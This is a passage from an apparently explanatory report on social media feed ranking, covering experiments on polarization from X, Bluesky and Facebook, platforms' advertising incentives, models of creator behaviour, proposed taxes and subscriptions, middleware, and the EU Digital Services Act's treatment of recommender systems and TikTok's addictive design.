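Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with these 2.1 and see the beginnings of a replicable result. Both changes are in the same direction, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties, and part of it seems to come from people feeling less warm toward their own party. The participants also differed a great deal. Those in the X experiment averaged 44 minutes a day on the site, and the researchers excluded anyone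 whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened.

### A new feed on Bluesky

Both of those experiments rearranged feeds that a platform had already ranked. On Bluesky, William Brady and colleagues could build entire feeds themselves. Their paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026), reports the experiment in which a chronological feed contained less contentious material than an imitation of an engagement feed. A third group of participants used a new feed that the researchers called "diversified extremity".

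The new feed was meant to show more accurately what people on the network were saying, by giving less prominence to the small group of users who post constantly and often angrily. Brady told Kellogg Insight that it involved no top-down decision about content. But according to Northwestern University, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which is hard to reconcile with Brady's description. Users of the new feed saw less outrage and toxicity than users of the engagement feed, but some of that difference follows directly from the design. A referee raised this in the paper's *Peer Review File*, describing the measure of what people saw as "almost like a manipulation check". Another referee pointed out that a truly representative feed might be the most polarizing of all.

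After the election, users of the engagement feed perceived more dislike of the other party among people in their network than users of the chronological feed did. The difference was about 4.5 points, according to a third-party summary of the paper. The new feed did not significantly change this belief.

The engagement feed also made people worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic political posts. They underestimated other people's tolerance, which nobody had predicted. Brady's guess is that toxic posts appear alongside objections to them, which makes disapproval look widespread. The new feed made these judgments more accurate, but it's debatable whether that is an improvement, since people who overestimate how much others disapprove of insults may well be more polite as a result.

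No feed detectably changed participants' own hostility or their views on issues, but the experiment had little chance of finding such a change. It was designed to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, seven times the size of the effect the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found, and a referee had warned at the planning stage that effects in this field are usually much smaller than 0.2.

After the election, users of the new feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Users in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had worse experiences, but the two studies used different baselines. Stray and colleagues tested rankings against those that large companies had refined through years of A/B tests, while Brady and colleagues tested theirs against an engagement feed they had built themselves, which is presumably easier to beat. Bluesky's users also lean left, and their candidate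 had just lost, so they may have been unusually inclined to enjoy a feed with less politics in it.

### Why did Meta's experiments find nothing?

Before these studies, the best evidence came from experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 election. They tested three changes to Facebook's feed, including a chronological feed, and none had a detectable effect on affective polarization.

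*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that people become polarized in "echo chambers" of their own side's opinions. For three months, Facebook showed about half of 23,377 volunteers fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. The researchers found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they had preregistered. Treated users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which slightly offset the treatment.

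In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from people's feeds for three months. According to a George Washington University summary of the study, people saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. Their knowledge of the news also fell, but their opinions did not change.

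Low statistical power can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's experiments were larger than any of the later ones and could detect effects on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027. Even if Meta's estimates were exactly zero, the difference could easily be due to chance, given both margins of error. The two sets of results may not conflict. People describe one as "no effect" and the other as "an effect" because they fall on different sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

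The X experiment is harder to reconcile with Meta's. If we assume that ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, a change of 2.11 degrees is about 0.08 standard deviations. Meta's experiments would almost certainly have detected a change of that size.

Duration doesn't explain that difference. Participants in the X experiment had altered feeds for a week, while those in the like-minded-sources experiment had them for at least six weeks before the surveys used to measure the effects. Nyhan and colleagues concede, however, that no experiment of this length can measure the effect of years of using Facebook.

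The amount of change doesn't explain it either, at least when measured in posts. Meta could alter the feed on its own servers, without relying on a desktop browser, and the average treated user saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143. But most of those posts had little to do with politics, which made up only about 7% of a typical Facebook feed. Anything a like-minded friend posted counted, including holiday photos. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or roughly one fewer each day. In the X experiment, about a third of the feed was political at the start, and the treatment removed nearly all of the hostile political posts.

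The best available explanation for the difference in results is therefore what each experiment changed. Meta's experiments varied where posts came from and how they spread, while the later experiments selected posts by their content. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team gives much the same explanation. But nobody has tested the two approaches side by side, and the challenge's results fit this explanation only loosely. Demoting toxic posts did well, but so did Add News, which demoted nothing. Diverse Approval, the most direct attempt at bridging, had the smallest estimated effect of the five.

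Differences in measurement probably contributed too. Piccardi and colleagues asked one direct question the day after the treatment ended and don't know whether the effect lasted longer. A broad set of questions asked weeks into a treatment could miss a feeling that comes and goes with the day's posts.

Meta's experiments also only reduced exposure, for ethical reasons, and Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded posts might do more harm than removing them does good. In the X experiment, adding about 11 hostile posts a day cooled people's feelings by roughly as much as pushing down 85 a day warmed them. The confidence intervals are so wide that this only hints that adding a post has more effect than pushing one down.

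The effect may also depend on the platform. The challenge changed three feeds at once, so its results don't show which one was responsible. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before treatment, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which is not significant. This is consistent with most of the effect coming from X, but the group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

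### Who took part

More than 250,000 people started the challenge's screening questions, about 17,000 installed the extension, and just over half of those kept it for a week. Of the 9,386 in the final sample, 53% answered at least one follow-up survey and 40% answered the last one. Treated and control participants dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them is still fair. But it measures the effect only on people willing to let researchers record and alter their feeds for months in return for $10 and a chance to win $500.

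These participants also estimated that they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, whereas most people mainly use their phones. In the challenge, 62% leaned Democratic, and in the X experiment, 66% were Democrats, but neither study found that the effect on polarization differed by party.

All of these experiments took place in the United States around a presidential election. Hostile posts may be most common then, with the most to gain from removing them, but opinions may also be hardest to shift, as Nyhan and colleagues suggest. Results from a two-party country don't transfer easily to one with six parties, where it isn't clear whom respondents should rate on the feeling thermometer.

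### What if everyone's feed changed?

Like Meta's experiments, the challenge changed only its participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues expect, for three reasons, that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone.

The first is that they couldn't alter feeds on phones. This is the most solid of the three, and it allows a rough calculation if we assume the effect grows in proportion to the share of a person's use that the ranking covers. For someone who does half of their scrolling on a computer, covering the phone as well would double the effect, from 0.027 to 0.054 standard deviations. For someone who does 30% there, the minimum for joining the study, the effect would slightly more than triple, to 0.09. Even that would undo less than a tenth of the rise in affective polarization in the United States over the past 40 years.

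They also expect the effect to spread between users, because less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts. The evidence on this is mixed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants' own posts became less toxic. But in the Bluesky experiment, the feed made no significant difference to what people posted, liked or shared. According to the summary of that paper, only 13.6% of participants ever reacted to a toxic post, and the most active 5% made three-quarters of those reactions. If so few people spread this material, making everyone else slightly less polarized may not reduce it much.

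The third reason is that journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. This could easily be the largest of the three effects, and it is the hardest to predict. Publishers and political parties responded to Facebook's ranking formula after 2018. They might respond to this one by writing more thoughtfully, or only by gaming its classifiers. The experiment can't show which, because the people whose posts it promoted didn't know it was happening.

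The three arguments make a larger effect more likely than a smaller one, but they don't establish how much larger. The announcement goes further and describes the effects as "permanent, and potentially compounding", which the published results don't show. They average the two follow-up surveys, so we can't tell whether the effect grew or faded between them, and nobody surveyed participants after the extension was gone. Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, but Facebook's test of its clickbait terms had opposite results after one month and after two years.

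### Is a small effect worth having?

Researchers often express effects like these as years of change in polarization. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 thermometer degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of that rise. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, used a similar comparison when he told Science Media Centre Spain that the two-degree shift on X was meaningful.

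The conversion depends heavily on the choice of measure. A rise of 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years is about 0.027 a year, so on that measure the challenge's main result reverses one year of the trend instead of two and a half. This is approximate because the two figures come from different samples. The comparison can also mislead readers into thinking that a ranking would keep removing a year or two of polarization every year, when the experiment measured a single shift.

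A fairer comparison is with other ways of reducing hostility, most of which are one-off exercises. Stray and colleagues cite a review that found these produced an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. That is more than three times their own result, but the review raised serious doubts about whether such effects last or could reach many people. A platform can change its ranking for hundreds of millions of people at once and keep the change in place, without users having to sign up for anything.

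The drawbacks would reach the same number of people as the benefits, however. If a ranking lowers polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and worsens people's experience by 0.038, applying it to a few hundred million people increases both totals but doesn't change the trade-off. The best candidate is therefore Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which lowered polarization by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant decline in reported experience. It was the only success among five rankings, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

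Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people use rankings like these on Bluesky and related apps. It should show whether people want such a feed when they aren't paid to use it, but not what happens when a whole platform changes, because the people who seek out a calmer feed are probably not the ones who post insults.

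## Why do platforms keep ranking for engagement, and what would change their incentives?

A ranking that makes people slightly less hostile won't reach many of them unless a large platform wants to run it. Most large platforms earn their money from advertising, which shapes what they want from a feed.

### From attention to revenue

In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue, or almost 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). For such a company, revenue is roughly the product of three numbers:

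advertising revenue = time spent × ads shown per minute × average price per ad

Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which explains nearly all of its 26% revenue growth. Ranking mainly affects the number of ads shown, by increasing the time people spend on the platform. Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with increasing time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads in one quarter.

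If the other two numbers stayed the same, a ranking that cut time spent on Meta's apps by 1% would cost the company about $630 million a quarter. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers bidding for fewer slots would push up the price. But Meta (2026) reported costs 68% higher than a year before and operating income 37% lower, so it has less money to spare.

Few engineers work on revenue directly. They try to improve metrics that can change within a short A/B test, and managers turn those metrics into goals. In February 2026, during a trial in Los Angeles over harm to young users, a lawyer showed Mark Zuckerberg internal documents about such goals. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* describes "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg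 had told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* that he testified at the trial that the company once had such goals but had deliberately moved away from them.

Even if a milestone is only a forecast, a team will have to explain a ranking change that lowers a number in the company's plan. It may never find out if a change makes users a little more irritable.

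Zuckerberg also defended time spent as a stand-in for value, assuming that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". That may well be true, but it doesn't mean that people value whatever they use more, as the two-selves model shows.

### What else a platform might want

Platforms have reasons besides advertising to rank things as they do. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare recommendations with the advice of someone who has no stake in the outcome. They list fifteen other objectives that can make a platform's recommendations differ from that advice.

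| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the platform's wider ecosystem; preserving its position as a gateway |
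| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

The list covers shops and app stores as well as feeds, so some entries matter little here. It is useful because it separates creating advertising space from engagement and retention, whereas critics of feeds usually treat all three as one thing. Long sessions, which create space for ads immediately, often go together with users being satisfied enough to return the next month, but they did not in Facebook's two-year test of its clickbait terms.

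Franck and Peitz also describe an "inferential gap" between a design and the objective behind it. A platform could give replies a high weight to retain users, to sell advertising or because its owner likes argument, and the published code would look the same in each case. A policy that changes only the advertising incentive might therefore do little on a platform whose owner mainly wants influence.

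### A game with two platforms

A company that wanted to change its ranking might still fear losing users to a rival that kept ranking for engagement. Suppose two platforms compete for the same users, and each can either rank for engagement or switch to a ranking that serves users better but leads them to spend less time on the platform. The table gives their profits in invented units, with platform A's first.

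| | B ranks for engagement | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A ranks for engagement** | 10, 10 | 12, 6 |
| **A switches** | 6, 12 | 9, 9 |

If B ranks for engagement, A earns 10 by doing the same and 6 by switching. If B switches, A earns 12 by staying with engagement and 9 by switching too. Ranking for engagement earns A more whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both rank for engagement and each earn 10.

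The platforms would each lose 1 by switching together, so they have no reason to seek an agreement. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if they could bind themselves to cooperate. A voluntary pledge would require the platforms to give up money for other people's benefit. The switch is worthwhile for society only if users and everyone else gain more than the 2 units the platforms lose.

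Now suppose a government charges each platform for ranking by engagement. If its rival still ranks by engagement, a platform does better by switching once the charge exceeds 4, the difference between 10 and 6. If the rival has switched, a charge above 3 is enough. A charge above 4 therefore makes switching the better choice whatever the rival does. At a charge of 5, for example, both platforms switch, pay nothing to the government and earn 9 each, only 1 less than when both ranked by engagement.

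With a charge between 3 and 4, each platform would switch if it expected the other to, but not otherwise. A credible promise to switch at the same time could then persuade both to do it. A subsidy could produce the same result as the charge, but the public would have to pay each platform more than 4 to cover a loss that turns out to be 1.

### Does switching really cost anything?

The game assumes that a platform loses by switching alone. But in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, some of the new rankings increased the time people spent on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the "Pareto frontier", the set of rankings at which any further gain for society must hurt the business. A platform short of that frontier could do better for both society and its business. In the game, switching alone might then be worth 10.5 instead of 6, and no charge would be necessary.

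The result supports this only for some rankings on one platform. The researchers also measured time spent, not advertising revenue, and people can spend more time on a feed because it makes them want to keep scrolling.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, provide better evidence that recommender systems miss profitable improvements. They studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

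Their explanation is that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them these videos, so it collected too little data to correct its recommendations. When the campaign forced the system to show the videos, those users watched them, and the system updated its estimates. If that is right, a system built to find engaging content had been missing some of it. By the earlier rough calculation, 2.18% more use would be worth over a billion dollars a quarter to a company of Meta's size.

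The experiment is also a warning. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but better information about people's tastes made the platform harder to stop using, without necessarily making it better for them.

Vendrov and Nixon asked in 2019 why companies weren't already building better-aligned feeds. They reasoned that somebody would have done it if it were cheap and profitable, which left three possible explanations: aligned feeds aren't worth much commercially, they are very hard to build, or the research is a public good that each company would rather someone else paid for. They favoured a mixture of the last two and compared this to image recognition, where Google invested heavily only after academics had made the breakthrough.

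Seven years later, outsiders have built working classifiers and tested them in the field, so the cost of research is a weaker excuse. Poor information still matters, because the usual one- or two-week tests miss slow improvements. Inertia probably matters too, since a new objective disrupts the goals of many teams at once. Long experiments inside the platforms could show whether these problems or a real loss of revenue keep companies from changing their rankings. If a company saw that a better ranking paid for itself after six months and still refused to adopt it, it would have to have another reason from Franck and Peitz's list.

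### How creators respond to a ranking

People make posts partly to suit the feed, although the discussion so far has treated posts as fixed. A platform also has to keep these people posting. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that can use a viewer's attention to show either an advertisement or a creator's post. Showing the post rewards the creator and encourages more effort next time.

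In their model, the platform's best plan includes what they call attention subsidies. The platform sometimes shows viewers posts that aren't worth their time, because the exposure motivates the creator to make better ones that other viewers will enjoy. The least able creators get no attention, while those just above the cut-off get a substantial amount. A platform may therefore show someone an irrelevant post to reward its creator, rather than because it misjudged the viewer's tastes.

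Whether that payment improves quality depends on what the feed rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into both quality and tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort and annoy users, who skip any post that would leave them worse off.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, engagement equals quality plus tricks, and the user's benefit equals quality minus tricks. A video of quality 1 can carry 1 unit of tricks before viewers refuse it, which gives it an engagement score of 2. A video of quality 3 can carry 3 units and score 6. At these limits, the better video contains more tricks, and neither video benefits the viewer. Immorlica and colleagues found the same positive correlation between quality and tricks in Twitter data.

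Immorlica and colleagues also prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than showing them random posts, and can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement from a fixed set of posts, but creators change what they post in response to the ranking. This is another reason to doubt that switching away from engagement ranking must cost a platform money. However, the comparison with quality ranking assumes that the platform can observe quality directly, which the researchers acknowledge is an idealisation.

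They also find that a reform making tricks more costly for creators can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

### When the algorithm learns too slowly

*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a problem that arises even when a platform measures exactly what users value. In the paper's model, one user arrives in each round and the platform recommends one creator. The platform can't see new posts in advance, so it relies on each creator's record. Creators choose how much effort to put into each post. Each recommendation adds 1 to a creator's payoff, while effort reduces the payoff whether or not the creator is recommended. Creators also care less about future rounds than the present one.

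The platform uses a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which favours creators with better records. Its learning rate determines how strongly it favours them. Designers usually lower this rate over time so that the algorithm stabilises instead of reacting to every fluctuation. But as the rate falls, a single good post does less to improve its creator's chances of being recommended.

If the cost of a post is the square of the effort, the limit on effort in equilibrium is simple:

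effort ≤ learning rate × d / (1 − d)

Here d is what a recommendation in the next round is worth to the creator today. If d is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds so far, effort can't exceed 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.009 after a million.

Hu and colleagues keep creators' effort from fading over time by having the algorithm penalise low-quality posts, much as a moderator would. Effort still shrinks as more creators compete. The simplest version requires the platform to see the quality of every creator's posts, including those it didn't recommend. Real platforms keep adjusting to recent behaviour, so their creators probably face a stronger incentive than creators in this model. If a platform measured clicks instead of quality, the same penalty would punish creators for failing to attract clicks.

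### Did publishers change what they made?

Facebook's 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interactions" is the best-documented case. According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that one of BuzzFeed's posts had succeeded by getting people to argue about race, while its news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. He blamed the new ranking. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so it had reason to complain about any change that hurt its reach.

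Figures from outside the company are consistent with his account. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports data from the tracking company NewsWhip that showed a rise in articles on divisive topics. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of party pages, which found that Republican groups benefited in the period after the change even though Democratic groups posted more often. One of the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

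These figures show what succeeded, not what people chose to make. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, offer slightly more direct evidence of those choices. After Facebook demoted "engagement bait", referrals from Facebook to recently established news sites fell relative to those from Twitter. The researchers found some evidence that sites with more internet know-how recovered faster, which suggests that those sites adapted to the new rule. It is unclear whether they did so with better journalism or subtler bait. A separate change that promoted friends' posts had no detectable effect on referrals to news sites.

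This evidence and the warnings in Facebook's own documents make it likely that creators respond to rankings, but nobody has measured how much. A platform could measure this by announcing a new ranking to some creators before others and comparing what they post.

### Taxing advertising or attention

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed in 2024 that the United States tax digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year at 50%. They hoped to make business models that don't depend on advertising more attractive. The two-platform game shows why those alternatives are essential. If both of a platform's options earn their money from advertising, a 50% tax halves the payoffs from 10, 12, 6 and 9 to 5, 6, 3 and 4.5. Ranking for engagement is still the dominant strategy, though both companies earn less.

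The result changes if a platform that switches can rely on untaxed revenue, such as subscriptions. With the same numbers, switching alone is then worth 6, while staying is worth 10 minus the tax, so a tax rate above 40% would make switching the dominant strategy. This relies on the strong assumption that subscriptions could replace all the advertising revenue.

Platforms may also have little reason to change their ranking in response to a tax if they can pass it on to advertisers. Austria introduced a 5% tax on online advertising in 2020, and Google responded by adding a 5% surcharge to advertisements shown there.

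A tax on advertising could also lead platforms to show users more irrelevant posts. In Chen and colleagues' model of creators' incentives, when each advertisement earns more, the platform rewards its best creators with money instead of showing their posts to uninterested viewers. A tax that made each advertisement less profitable should have the opposite effect. The model has a single platform with no competitors, so this is a reason for caution rather than a forecast.

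A tax on attention, for instance per hour of use, would directly tax the quantity that engagement ranking is meant to increase, but it would treat all hours alike. In the two-selves example, a session of 14 items could bring the user a benefit of 7 or of 1, and the platform would owe the same for both. Companies could also move features into separate apps to stay below a tax threshold.

Charging platforms for ranking by engagement, as in the game, avoids that problem but requires a legal definition of engagement. A platform could shift weight from clicks to a survey question chosen because it predicts return visits, call the answers a non-engagement signal, and keep maximising much the same thing.

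### Subscriptions and advertiser pressure

A platform that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra hour of scrolling. It needs people to renew, and in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether the service is worth renewing. In the invented example, a platform that sells advertisements earns the most when sessions last 15 items, at which point the user's benefit is zero. A company that could charge users everything a session was worth to them would remove the moreishness entirely. Sessions would fall to 10 items, and the company could charge up to 5 per session.

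Real subscriptions fall far short of this ideal. People forget to cancel them, and companies often predict renewals from how much somebody uses the service, so engagement becomes a target again. Vendrov and Nixon list Netflix among systems that optimise easily measured numbers such as time spent, although it was then funded by subscriptions and carried no advertisements. Meta's paid version of Facebook and Instagram in Europe removes the advertisements but still ranks the feed to hold attention. A social network is also much less useful if a user's friends won't pay.

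Advertisers could press platforms for a better feed by withholding spending, but even a large financial loss doesn't guarantee a change. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020. Facebook's revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because it sells to millions of small businesses that can't easily go elsewhere. Advertiser pressure hurt Twitter much more. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half, yet the company did not adopt the kind of feed its advertisers might have preferred.

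Most advertisers also want only to keep their brands from appearing beside insults. A platform can do that by moving the advertisements, without making the feed any healthier.

### Paying for better posts

If creators follow rewards, a platform or a foundation could pay them for bridging posts. But platforms supply only a small part of creators' income. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and 24.4% from platform payouts.

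If a creator has that average mix of income, and all of it rises and falls with audience size, doubling the platform's payouts for bridging posts would raise their income for the same audience from 100 to 124.4. The creator would gain by switching to bridging posts only if they lost less than about 20% of their audience. A bonus could persuade someone whose calmer posts do nearly as well, but it would be unlikely to outweigh a ranking that gives angry posts 50% more views. Changing the ranking would probably have more effect, because it also affects sponsorship income.

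Payments for bridging would also give creators another reason to game the metric used to measure it. There is little public evidence on how well such payments work.

Rewarding users with social approval costs less than paying them. Likes reward posts that people find agreeable, whether or not the posts are true. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (eLife, 2023), Globig, Holtz and Sharot tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons alongside the usual "like" and "dislike" in six experiments on simulated platforms, with 951 participants in total. When people's rewards and punishments depended on accuracy, they shared more true posts relative to false ones. The researchers did not find that engagement fell.

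That is encouraging for such a small change, but the participants had no followers to please or campaign to win. On a real platform, partisans could press "distrust" on any true story that embarrassed their side, as the Telegram channels did with Community Notes. Using a bridging formula to count the trust ratings would help, but it would also bring that formula's delays. The buttons also reward only accuracy, so a cruel post could still earn trust ratings if it were accurate.

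Prizes address Vendrov and Nixon's worry that nobody will pay for research everyone can use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that a competition can produce several workable rankings, but companies may not use them. Netflix awarded a $1 million prize in 2009 for better predictions of film ratings, in a contest it had designed itself, but never used the full winning system because the gain in accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. A prize for *adopting* a ranking would deal with this, but it would have to cover what the platform expects to lose, which only the platform knows. The platform could also collect the money and lower the weight of the new term a year later, unless somebody kept checking.

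### Publicly funded feeds

A public body could run a feed that doesn't need to sell anything, and Chen and colleagues' model gives an economic argument for doing so. An advertising-funded platform values viewers' benefit only as far as it can turn it into revenue, while a planner who cared about viewers would count all of it. The two would make the same choices if they had perfect information about viewers. Without it, they can differ on which creators get exposure and whether subjects with small audiences survive.

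Public broadcasters such as the BBC and Germany's ZDF already run recommender systems for their own programmes. Only some of that experience would transfer to social media, because a broadcaster has commissioned or bought everything in its catalogue, while a social feed has to rank whatever its users post. A new public network would also start without its users' friends, and most people open social media apps because their friends are there.

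Public money doesn't remove the temptation to chase attention either. Managers who have to defend a budget will want to show that many people use the service, and the number of visits is the easiest evidence to produce. Ministers might also pressure the people who set the ranking weights. Long-term funding and an independent board would reduce that risk. A citizens' assembly of the kind Ovadya proposes could choose the service's aims, since the law could require a public body, unlike Facebook, to follow them.

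It would be cheaper to fund a ranking than a whole network, if existing networks let outside rankings in.

### Middleware

Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. The browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge worked in much this way. It needed no cooperation from the platforms, but it couldn't reach people's phones. Bluesky, by contrast, was designed for middleware. When a user opens a custom feed, this happens:

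1. Bluesky's servers send a request to whoever runs the feed, identifying the user's account.
2. The operator's software chooses and orders posts by any method it likes, and sends back a list of their addresses.
3. Bluesky fetches the posts, applies the user's blocks and moderation settings, and displays the result.

Users can also move their accounts to another host and keep their followers. This data portability matters because middleware alone leaves the platform in control. The company can still cut off access or make outside feeds hard to find in its menus.

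People had built tens of thousands of custom feeds for Bluesky by 2024, on subjects from astronomy to cats. That number is weak evidence of how many people read them, because new users start with feeds that Bluesky provides and have to look for others. Few people change defaults on other platforms, and there is no strong reason to think that people who join Bluesky after the enthusiasts will be very different. Bluesky is also small, with about 40 million registered accounts in late 2025. Even if all of them used custom feeds, they would equal little more than 1% of the 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

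Middleware raises fewer privacy problems on Bluesky than it would elsewhere, because posts there are public. A feed's operator still learns which accounts open it and when, which is sensitive if the feed is about an illness or a sexual preference. On Facebook, middleware would have to read posts that people meant only for their friends. Even if the user agreed to this, the friends who wrote the posts would not have. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and in 2018 it said that up to 87 million people's data might have reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica that way. Ranking posts on the user's own phone would avoid sending them to anyone, but the phone would have to run a capable model, and the feed's operator would learn less about what works.

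Someone also has to pay for the servers, and Bluesky doesn't routinely share revenue with feed operators. Hobbyists can afford to run a simple feed that matches keywords, but processing every post with a language model costs much more. Donations and grants may cover a few such feeds. Some operators have turned to sponsored posts, and an operator who earns money per view has the same reason to favour engagement as Meta does. Subscriptions would give middleware operators a better incentive, but each paid feed would have to compete with a free default.

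Even if all this were solved, whether portability would help depends on how people choose. In the two-platform game, a platform's payoff falls from 10 to 6 if it switches alone, because users drift to its rival. If portability makes leaving easier, more users might drift, and the payoff could fall to 4. A charge would then have to exceed 6 instead of 4 to make switching dominant. On the other hand, people choose a feed from a list more deliberately than they scroll to the next post, and they may choose differently when they aren't already in the middle of an argument. An experiment could test this by offering people a free choice of several feeds and asking a few weeks later, away from the app, whether they would choose the same one again.

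## What have lawmakers, regulators and courts demanded of feeds?

Lawmakers have mostly tried to change feeds with rules rather than charges or subsidies. The European Union has gone furthest. In November 2026 its executive arm, the European Commission, directly challenged a large platform's engagement ranking for the first time. In the United States, a few states have restricted children's feeds. Families, school districts and state governments have also sued platforms. American lawmakers have less room to act because the Constitution protects at least some ranking as speech.

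### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA does not tell companies what to rank for. Since August 2023, however, four of its articles have affected how the largest platforms rank:

- Article 27 makes platforms explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change them.
- Article 38 makes the largest platforms offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests or behaviour from personal data.
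- Article 34 makes them assess systemic risks at least once a year, including how their recommender systems contribute. These risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental well-being.
- Article 35 makes them take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the ranking.

A company can meet Article 27 by describing its feed in words, without giving the numerical weights. The description "We consider whether you are likely to reply" was true of X's formula both when a reply had a weight of 13.5 and when it had a weight of 5. A user who read that in the terms and conditions could not work out whether the feed would rank the friend's photo or the angry political post higher.

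Article 38 covers only profiling, so a platform can still rank a feed by what other people engage with. When TikTok introduced a feed without profiling in 2023, it replaced personalised recommendations with videos popular nearby and around the world.

Users also have to be able to find the option and keep it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. The court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to save users' choices.

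The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. A company that expected a better ranking to cost 1% of its revenue every year would take six years to lose as much as the largest possible fine. That might persuade it to change its ranking, if it thought such a fine was likely. Fines so far have been much smaller, as Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* ("EU Commission considers TikTok's feed harmful"). The first, €120 million against X in December 2025, was unrelated to ranking.

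### The finding on addictive design

The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it published preliminary findings on the app's "addictive design", meaning its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission lists as evidence TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction.

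The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users into an "autopilot mode" that can weaken their self-control. It also found that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, including how often people opened the app and how long minors used it at night. Users could easily dismiss TikTok's tools for limiting screen time, and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls.

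The European Commission said that TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by gradually disabling features such as infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and adapting its recommender system. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law*.

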